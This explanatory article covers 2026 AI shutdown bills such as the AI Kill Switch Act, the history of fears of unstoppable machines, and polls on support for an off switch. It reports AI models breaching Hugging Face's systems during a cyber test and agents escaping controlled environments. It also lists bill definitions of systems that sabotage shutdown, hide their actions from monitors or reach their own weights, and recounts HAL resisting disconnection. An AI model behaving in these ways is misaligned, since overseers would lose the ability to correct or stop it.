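# Public reactions to proposals to switch off AI, and why people who fear AI keep using it

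## What do governments propose when they propose to switch off AI?

An off switch for artificial intelligence (AI), usually called a "kill switch" in bills and headlines, is a technical means of stopping an AI system. In 2026 several members of the United States Congress introduced bills that would make AI companies build such a switch, or let the government order them to use it. In the United Kingdom, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and the Labour MP Alex Sobel also put forward shutdown proposals. In polls, large majorities favoured an off switch. Over the same period, more people used AI and opinions of it worsened, often among the same people.

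The nickname is used for laws that would do very different things, so it is hard to know what those majorities favour without looking at the proposals.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so drafters usually define frontier models by how much money or computing power the developer used to build them. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A shutdown power is a government's legal authority to order a company to slow, suspend or stop an AI system.

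A law about switching off AI can do any of three things. It can require a company to build a way to stop its own AI system but let the company decide when to use it. It can give officials the power to order a shutdown. Or it can ban or suspend the development of systems that do not exist yet. A temporary suspension, or pause, leaves existing systems running. Neither of the first two measures guarantees the other. Officials may have no authority to make a company use its off switch, and a company ordered to shut down its system may have no quick way to do so.

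### Where a switch can act

Most of the proposals concern models that are already running. Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it behaves. The company loads copies of the weights onto many servers and uses them to respond to users' requests, a process called inference. A company that controls the servers can stop inference or take a milder step, such as slowing responses, closing particular accounts, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. It can do this quickly and undo it later because it still has the weights. But the company can switch off only the copies it controls. If somebody, or the system itself, has taken the weights elsewhere and is running them there, that copy will keep running even if the company turns off all its own servers.

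A government could also control the specialised chips that frontier models need in large numbers. It can restrict who may buy them, and in principle it could require chips that stop working unless their authorisation is renewed. These controls apply whatever model the chips are running. Restrictions on sales work slowly, though, because they don't affect chips already installed.

Last, a proposal can target the power and network connections of data centres, the buildings that house the servers. Cutting the power stops everything inside, including the work of customers who have nothing to do with the dangerous system. Cutting the network is a little more selective, since it prevents a system from acting on the outside world but leaves the machines on. Some proposals target data centres without switching anything off. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, brought a bill to the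 U.S. Congress (2026) on 25 March that would let existing data centres keep running but stop the construction of new ones until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI.

### The breach that gave the bills their moment

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that two of its models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI datasets. Hugging Face had reported the breach the week before. *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, published by PYMNTS, reports that OpenAI had been testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not yet released.

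Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Lieu's office had the text before the announcement. The sponsor's draft of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, eight days earlier. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to the hack in its headline, and the disclosure did bring the bill attention and may have affected when it was introduced. The sponsors also cited the government's June 2026 order concerning Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic.

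The breach had a more direct part in what came next. The sponsors of another House bill named it in September as a reason to act. In the same month, ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track the pending AI bills, citing incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running code or using other software.)

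### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

The U.S. Congress lists the bill as H.R. 9917. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, acting through its cyber-defence arm, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

Whether the law applies depends on two dollar thresholds. An AI system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company is a "covered entity" if it operates such a system, makes it available to outsiders through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The department would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year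 after that, taking into account the burden on small businesses, the national security importance of a company's work, and how a developer makes its weights available.

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring a graduated scheme, in which the company can slow the system, reduce its computing power, disable a single capability, or hand the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies "would be required" to be able to take several of these milder steps, but the bill would let the Secretary decide against requiring them.

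Companies would have 15 days from becoming aware of a "covered incident" to report it to the department. The definition has four branches, and an event that falls under any one of them is enough:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
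- concealment, by the system, of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The bill defines that last phrase more broadly than ordinary use does, to cover any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples are serious: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitoring mechanism, and gaining access to its own weights. But the definition is not limited to these examples, and read literally, it could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction. A separate requirement that the response be proportionate limits what the department can do.

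Once the Secretary determines that a covered incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to act, up to and including a full shutdown. As Anadolu Agency pointed out, the department would get no direct access to the company's servers, so the company would have to carry out the order itself. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance through audits or inspections. Because the weights are preserved, the same model could run again later. The bill sets no time limit on an order and, apart from appeals, no procedure for lifting one.

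A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the Secretary, and must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition is denied. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Violations would generally carry fines of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders, so a company that defied an order for a year would owe at most about $7.3 billion. Trivial violations and technical defects do not count if the company fixes them within 30 days.

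The text exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, and it requires the department to report to Congress only when it issues an order. Many incidents could therefore stay out of public view.

The other is timing. The bill does not let the Secretary order a shutdown merely because a model looks dangerous, although the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) described a power to slow or shut down a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds preventive. Evidence of a credible risk matters only under the graduated scheme, which concerns what companies must be able to do. Still, three of the four branches require no damage. A system caught hiding its actions from a monitor would be enough, so the department could act before a catastrophe, but only after the system had misbehaved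 and someone had noticed.

### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

If the bill had been law in July 2026, with its definitions as drafted, the size test would have been the easy part to apply. Each of the two OpenAI models very probably took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and an unreleased model can meet the test because it is based only on the cost of development.

The company test is harder to apply. No clause in the bill exempts unreleased systems, but a covered entity must offer "such technology" to third parties and must have earned $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court applied those words one model at a time, the pre-release system would fall outside the law because it has no customers or revenue. So would GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that earned nothing in 2025. Every model would be exempt during its first calendar year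 on the market, when it is most likely to be at the frontier. The sponsors can hardly have wanted that. On a broader reading, OpenAI qualifies through its established products, and its duties then extend to any "covered technology of such covered entity", released or not. The wording permits this reading, and the department could adopt it by rule, but the bill as drafted does not settle the question.

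The bill also has an exclusion for testing, so an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. OpenAI was running a test, but Hugging Face's systems were real, belonged to somebody else, and were not part of a controlled environment. The better view is that the exclusion stopped applying when the models got into those systems. A lawyer for OpenAI would reply that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and that an accident during a test is still part of the test.

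If the exclusion does not apply, the breach must still fit one of the four branches. Reports of it mentioned no deaths, no damage near $100 million and no resistance to a shutdown instruction. Establishing concealment would require the models' logs. The breach probably fits the remaining branch, loss of control, since OpenAI did not intend its models to break into another company. This is open to argument because the bill refers to unintended goals, and a model that breaks into an outside company to do well on a hacking test is pursuing the goal its developer set, though by means the developer never wanted.

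So the breach would probably have been a covered incident, if the company test is read generously and the testing exclusion narrowly. It is uncomfortable that the case that made the bill famous depends on two judgement calls. The practical effect would also have been modest. OpenAI went public with the breach about a week after Hugging Face's report, within the 15 days if they are counted from that report. An order to stop running the two models could have prevented another breach, but it would have come too late for Hugging Face.

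### The other bills

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, has a simpler plan. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. A News reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the mandate was too open-ended. He proposed a committee to study the matter instead, but Kennedy declined.

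The Stop Rogue AI Act is meant to help organisations control the AI agents running on their own networks. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. Organisations often don't know they have these agents, because an employee activated one or a supplier embedded one in its software. According to an announcement from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, would write guidance on how to find every agent, verify who built it, monitor it, and revoke its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. The announcement mentions no government power to order a shutdown. Revoking an agent's access removes it from one network, but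 the underlying model keeps running for everyone else.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, go furthest. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced their bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and they introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

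The ban's scope depends on how it defines artificial superintelligence, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published more than one definition. Their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, sets a lower bar. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Both versions also include any system able to disempower humanity. The press release's performance threshold would affect only future systems, but the summary's might also apply to products already on sale, in which case the bill would switch off existing AI as well as ban new systems.

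The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas the Kill Switch Act makes companies preserve the weights of a model they have shut down. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

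| Bill | Who would hold the switch | What would trigger it | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | The company, under orders from the Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | Introduced 23 July 2026; no roll-call vote as of early October |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company alone | The company's own decision | Fast-track request blocked 16 September 2026 |
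| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | The organisation whose network the agent is on | None needed: it may revoke access at any time | Introduced 9 September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | A system that meets the definition of superintelligence; the pause would begin at once | Introduced 23 September 2026 |

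The Kill Switch Act has kept gaining cosponsors. The tracking site PolicyRisk listed at least eleven by 5 October. Eight of them, all Democrats, had signed since the start of that month. The earlier cosponsors include the Republicans Moran and Anna Paulina Luna.

### Forerunners

Such proposals predate 2026. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that the person overseeing a particular use can bring the system to a halt in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on what people use it for, such as hiring or policing, and much less on how capable it is. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.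 Some headlines called this a kill switch too, though it is closer to a voluntary, conditional promise to pause.

The Kill Switch Act most closely resembles SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. SB 1047 also used a figure of $100 million, for the cost of training a model, together with a threshold of computing power. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy in the developer's control. H.R. 9917 does not mention training, and its revenue test uses the previous year's sales. Under SB 1047, the unreleased OpenAI model of July 2026 would have needed an off switch from the first day of its training, regardless of customers or income. Neither bill settles how to shut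 down copies that the developer no longer controls. SB 1047 excluded them from its definition of a full shutdown, and H.R. 9917 lists the release of weights among the factors for the department to consider when it writes the rules.

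## How old is the public fear of machines that cannot be stopped?

The fear appeared in fiction before computers existed. The English novelist Samuel Butler published *Erewhon* in 1872. Its narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machinery after a scholar convinced them that machines would evolve until they replaced humanity. Fear among the public is harder to date, because useful survey evidence about computers begins in 1963 and a theme can be popular in novels for decades without worrying many people.

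### From Erewhon to HAL

The fear's best-known word is "robot", which comes from the Czech for forced labour and first appeared in *R.U.R.*, a play the Czech writer Karel Čapek published in 1920. His robots are artificial workers made of organic matter. A company ships them around the world until people hardly work and robots fight their wars. Then the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder. Čapek added an explanation of why nobody stopped in time. Under siege, the company's business manager says that customers, not the directors, decided how many robots the factory made. The managers hold out behind an electrified fence until the robots capture the power station.

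Alan Turing, the British mathematician, was already working with an electronic computer in Manchester when he spoke on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. If a machine could think, he told listeners, it might think more intelligently than people do. People might keep such machines in a subservient position, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but the species would still feel greatly humbled. He thought the danger remote, though "not astronomically remote". In another lecture of about the same date, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. Turing mentioned switching machines off only as a passing concession, and he did not ask whether anyone would know when to do it.

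In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off" if a machine acts faster than people can follow. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) used the example of existing draughts programs that learned from past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Such machines act quickly and do things their designers did not foresee. Wiener accepted that people can in principle always work out what a machine is doing, but they may need far longer than the machine takes to do it.

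Wiener compared the person at the switch to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they can no longer sense where their limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, so a better switch would not help him. Wiener advised people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want before they start it, if it will act too fast for them to interfere. His objection still applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, whose orders come after the fact.

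Wiener complained that the public was complacent about machines, not afraid of them. He wrote that the man in the street assumed nothing could come out of a machine that people had not put into it, and that people could therefore step in and change its course at any time. Many had "pooh-poohed" the dangers and dismissed Butler.

Eight years later, Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) showed an astronaut disconnecting the computer that runs his spaceship. The computer, HAL 9000, reports a fault that the crew cannot find, and two astronauts agree in private to disconnect it if it turns out to be wrong. They plan to cut its higher functions and leave the automatic systems running, which is close to the graduated shutdown in the 2026 bill. HAL reads their lips and kills four of the five people aboard. The survivor, Dave Bowman, reaches its memory units and removes them one by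 one while it pleads with him to stop. The machine in Wiener's paper is merely too fast, whereas HAL learns of the plan to switch it off and acts to prevent it. Kubrick and his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, also made the audience feel sorry for it.

### What the first surveys found

In 1963, three years after Wiener's complaint, interviewers in a national survey for IBM asked roughly 3,000 American adults how far they agreed with a series of statements about computers. Robert S. Lee, a researcher at the company, analyzed the answers using factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements on which people's answers rise and fall together. He published his analysis in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970.

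Lee found two largely independent beliefs about computers. One was that the computer was a beneficial tool that served human purposes. The other was that it was an awesome thinking machine, more or less autonomous, that could outdo people and make them feel small. A person's answers about the useful tool barely predicted their answers about the thinking machine. If people simply liked or disliked computers, those who agreed that computers would improve life would have tended to disagree that they were alarming.

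Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of people believe in the useful tool and 30% in the awesome thinking machine. If the beliefs are independent, 30% of those who hold the tool belief also hold the thinking-machine belief, the same share as among everyone else. Then 18% of the population (0.6 × 0.3) holds both beliefs, 42% only the tool belief, 12% only the thinking-machine belief, and 28% neither. If the beliefs excluded each other, nobody would hold both.

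Because the two beliefs are independent, persuading somebody that computers are useful need not make that person any less uneasy about them. It does not follow that many people are torn, since the number who hold both beliefs depends on how common each one is. In one common form of factor analysis, the researcher also instructs the program to keep the factors uncorrelated, so part of the independence comes from the method. The real evidence is how cleanly the statements sort into groups.

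In a small Australian study, *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (1986), Noble and O'Connor put fifteen statements, taken from Lee and one other source, to users of a university library's new computer catalogue and collected 271 valid responses. The statements again formed two groups, distrust and positive acceptance, but with some overlap. People who agreed that "the individual person will not count for very much anymore" scored high on distrust and also somewhat low on acceptance. Agreement that the machines could make important decisions better than people was linked about equally to both factors. Together the two factors accounted for less than a third of the variation in answers, so they left out much of what people thought about computers.

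The same library users accepted the catalogue at a rate of 95.6%, although many of them distrusted computers. The rate is inflated because they answered the questionnaire on the terminal they had come to use. Still, those who distrusted computers most also expected to use the catalogue less in future, so the distrust had some bearing on behaviour.

Other researchers found a similar pair of beliefs, but in a different balance. P. R. Morrison put Lee's questions to students at the same Australian university and reported in 1983 that the strongest factor was a negative one, made up of fears about lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and the power of computers over people's lives. This is weak evidence that public opinion had soured since 1963. The strongest factor in such an analysis is the one on which respondents differ most from one another, so it is a poor guide to how many of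 them are afraid. It is also hard to compare students in New South Wales with a national sample of American adults.

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine ran a national telephone survey of American attitudes to computers. David Ahl compared its results with those of a later survey by the magazine Creative Computing in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976). He described most of the magazine's respondents as remarkably optimistic about what computers could do for fields such as education, and more optimistic than the public of 1971. But 92% of the adults agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, and more than a third of respondents felt that computers dehumanised society to some extent. The comparison with 1971 is loose, because a magazine for computer enthusiasts is unlikely to have surveyed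 a representative sample. Neither survey supports the idea that the public was generally alarmed about computers in the 1970s.

### What the New York Times printed

Few surveys cover the following decades, so researchers have turned to newspapers. Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers rated each paragraph from pessimistic to optimistic and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed. The list defined loss of control as "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems" and gave as examples Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, and the film *Ex Machina*.

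Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if at least one of three workers ticked it. They chose this lenient rule after hand-checking paragraphs about military uses of AI. Requiring two ticks removed every false alarm but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Accepting one tick caught all the genuine cases that any worker had flagged, but was wrong about a fifth of the time. They did not publish a similar check for loss of control.

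Coverage of AI jumped from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, but the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Worries about machines without ethics and about lost jobs also became more common, as did hopes for healthcare. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when investors were leaving the field, and then declined.

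The loss-of-control figure rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years. There were so few AI articles in the 1980s that a handful of paragraphs could change the starting point a good deal, so I would trust the direction of the trend more than the multiple. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' labels and ran it on posts from the discussion site Reddit, where the theme also grew between 2010 and 2015. That makes it less likely that the trend was peculiar to one newspaper's editors, although Reddit's users in those years were not representative of the public.

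For articles published before 1986, the newspaper's archive offered only abstracts. Fast and Horvitz found 40 that referred to AI, the first from 1977, and 247 that mentioned robots. In the 1950s, "robot" usually meant a guided missile. The machines that Turing and Wiener worried about barely appeared in the news of their day.

Newspapers may lead public opinion, follow it or ignore it, and some of the rise in printed fear came from reporting on experts' worries. In 2008 and 2009 Horvitz himself co-chaired a panel of computer scientists that met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI, and a front-page story about the meeting appeared shortly before coverage rose sharply. One 2009 article that the study quotes as an example of the fear is about computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to loss of control. According to *Mapping Public Perception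 of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sanguinetti and Palomo found that news outlets conveyed "AI anxiety" by depicting AI as opaque, autonomous and independent of human control. This depiction resembles the awesome thinking machine that Lee described sixty years earlier.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe conducted in June 2018. More people supported developing AI (41%) than opposed it (22%), and 82% agreed that robots and AI need careful management. When Zhang and Dafoe described a future AI able to do most economically relevant work better than people, support fell to 31%, with 27% opposed, and 12% thought the outcome would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. Respondents ranked surveillance, fake content, cyber attacks and data privacy as the most important problems for the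 coming decade. Only a minority feared a machine that nobody could stop, and the fear was apparently not urgent.

### Has the fear grown?

Only a question repeated in the same words can show whether fear has changed, because different questions produce different numbers even on the same day. A higher figure from a later poll that asked a different question would not show that fear has grown since the 12% of 2018.

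No pollster appears to have asked the public over many years whether it fears being unable to stop a machine. The closest repeated question is about human survival. In spring 2015, the Monmouth University Poll (2015) asked Americans how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", and 44% were very or somewhat worried. When the Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in the last week of January 2023, 55% were. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Both polls interviewed random samples by telephone. Even with a generous allowance for weighting, the margin of error on the difference between them is about eight points, so a rise of eleven points is unlikely to be chance.

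In the same two polls, Monmouth also asked more generally whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more good than harm, more harm than good, or about equal amounts of each. The share of Americans answering "more harm" was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023, close to the 39% that another firm, Cambridge Reports, found when it asked the same question in 1987. Between 1987 and 2023, the share expecting more good fell from 20% to 9%, while the share expecting equal amounts rose from 29% to 46%. The question begins "If computer scientists really were able to develop" such computers, a hypothetical that suited 1987 better than 2023, when ChatGPT was already in use.

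The 2023 poll has the latest known results for both questions. Monmouth University has since closed its polling institute, so another pollster would have to continue the series.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has the best polling series that reaches 2026. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest survey, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), covered 3,488 adults in June 2026.

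| Question | Readings |
|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good (Cambridge Reports, then Monmouth University Poll) | 39% (1987), 42% (2015), 41% (2023) |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence (Monmouth University Poll) | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |

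Nearly all of the rise in Pew's more-concerned share came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The overall share has barely changed since, because opposite shifts in different age groups roughly cancelled out. From 2023 to 2026, the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults were the least worried group in 2021 and are now about as worried as any other age group.

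Pew's question covers any concern about AI, including job losses as well as loss of control. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61% to 73%. Much of the recent growth in young people's concern may therefore be about work.

YouGov, a polling firm that uses an opt-in panel (people who have signed up to answer online surveys, rather than a random sample), has more recently tracked how many Americans are concerned that AI might cause the end of the human race. In April 2023 about 46% were very or somewhat concerned, and in its 2025 polls the share was closer to 40%. These figures don't show a steady rise in fear, although the autumn 2026 polls on extinction were taken in a different news climate, after a summer of incidents.

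Differences in wording also make the figures from early 2023 hard to compare. Monmouth found 55% worried in January about a machine that "could eventually pose a threat", while YouGov found 46% concerned in April about one that would "cause the end". Their samples differed too, so the nine-point gap is not good evidence that fear fell during the months in which AI became front-page news. Pew's record of chatbot use has a similar break. According to a note in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), before 2026 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard of them. It then changed the question. Pew describes use as up substantially since 2024, which is very likely right, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

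### Old fear or new alarm?

Worry about human survival rose at some point between 2015 and January 2023, and general concern rose in the first half of 2023. People may have been responding to events and expert warnings. Or the fear that Lee measured in 1963 may have been there all along, and talking to ChatGPT brought it to mind.

The timing suggests that the famous warnings of 2023 should not get too much credit for public worry about AI, because a majority was already worried before they appeared. Monmouth finished its interviews on 30 January, two months after ChatGPT's release. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development came out in March, and the statement by leading researchers comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war as an extinction risk came out in May. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had given earlier warnings, but those made headlines in late 2014, before Monmouth's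 first poll, so they cannot account for a rise that came after it.

People who followed the subject were not more afraid either. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot about recent developments were worried about human existence, against 47% of those who had heard nothing, and Monmouth again found little difference in 2023. Among adults under 35, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12% to 45% between the two polls, but the share who were worried rose only from 42% to 46%, while it rose by twelve points in both older groups. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the subgroups are small. In 2015, the people who had heard most were also better educated, and better-educated people tended to worry less, which could mask a real effect of the news.

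Simply being reminded of an old story also doesn't easily explain the Monmouth result. The question itself describes the threat, so it reminded respondents in 2015 as much as in 2023, yet more people were worried in 2023. Something must have made the story more believable. The obvious candidate is a product that wrote fluent essays on request, which 60% of Americans had heard of by January 2023. Reminding could explain more of the result for Pew's vaguer question, where respondents supply their own reasons for concern.

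The cause of the jump in Pew's polling remains unclear. The December 2022 wave, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, showed no change, which suggests that the launch alone did little at first. By the next wave, in summer 2023, Americans had had months of both chatbots and warnings, and the poll cannot separate their effects. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) offers some evidence that the warnings contributed. It found Americans markedly more wary of AI in 2023 than in 2021, although they reported no more knowledge of it and no more daily contact with it. If people had not noticed themselves using AI more, their own experience is an unlikely source of the change, and what they heard from others is a likelier one.

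I lean towards thinking that the fear is old but has only recently become plausible. The share of people answering "more harm" has been flat since 1987, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts recently frightened the public. Novels, films and early surveys also recorded the fear long before 2023. But the balance between old fear and new plausibility probably differs by age. Adults under 30 kept growing more concerned for three years after the novelty of chatbots had worn off. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more over that period while thinking worse of it. Bad news about jobs explains young adults' growing concern better than memories of fictional machines like HAL do.

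Pew's next survey offers a cleaner test of whether AI incidents drive general concern. Its latest wave ended on 28 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If such incidents do drive concern, the next wave should show it clearly above the 50% to 52% recorded since 2023.

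## How many people want an off switch, and how firm is that wish?

A large majority of Americans agree with the idea of an off switch, but no pollster appears to have asked whether they would support an actual shutdown law.

The most quoted figure, 86%, comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The think tank surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, and asked whether they agreed with three statements about controlling AI.

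| Statement (shortened) | All who agreed | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 87% | 82% | 82% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 84% | 83% | 79% |

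Only 6% disagreed with the off switch, and 9% were not sure. The five-point gap between the parties could be due to chance, since each party's figure comes from roughly 350 people. Age made more difference. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 74% wanted the off switch and 77% wanted Congress to act on loss of control.

The institute recruited respondents from opt-in panels through a supplier called Cint Exchange. It weighted the sample to match its targets for gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 points for a simple random sample of 1,007 people. The institute's margin is wider because weighting makes some people count more than others, which leaves the sample about as precise as an unweighted one of 540.

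### What the 86% agreed to

The off-switch statement reads, "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." It leaves out who would control the switch, what would trigger it and what anyone would lose when it was used. The institute acknowledges that it specified no mechanism, and its report lists several, from controls on chips to cutting the power to a data centre. Voters who want companies to build and control the switch, as in Senator Kennedy's bill, would agree with the statement, and Rand Paul, who blocked that bill, could probably agree too. Voters who want the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns would also agree.

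Respondents were also endorsing a "guaranteed" result that no bill can ensure, because nobody can be certain of stopping a copy of a model that has left its developer's servers.

The statement about Congress has a different fault because it combines a claim that the risk is serious with a question about whether Congress should ensure that somebody deals with it. A respondent who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to monitor it cannot answer accurately.

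The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it also campaigns for AI safety rules, so it has a stake in the results. *New Polling*, its summary of surveys in closely fought districts, includes a call for "AI legislation now" from an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who refers to the surveys as "our polling". This doesn't make the numbers wrong. Unlike many campaigning organisations, the institute publishes every question in full, so anybody can check the wording against the headline.

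### Why support for a ban is both 63% and 21%

In other parts of the survey, the institute used forced choices, which make a respondent pick between two positions. Three of these concerned the regulation of advanced AI:

- mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%
- mandatory safety standards beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%
- a ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%

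Support for the ban was three times as high in one pairing as in the other, although its description was the same each time. The ban would make building more powerful AI illegal "for the time being", until research had shown that such systems would be safe.

Support for a ban can fall this way even when people's preferences are consistent. Suppose a voter likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least. She picks the ban when the only alternative is no regulation, but picks standards when they are offered. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 minus 21) switched from the ban to standards or to "not sure". The 63% therefore includes many people for whom a ban is the lesser evil.

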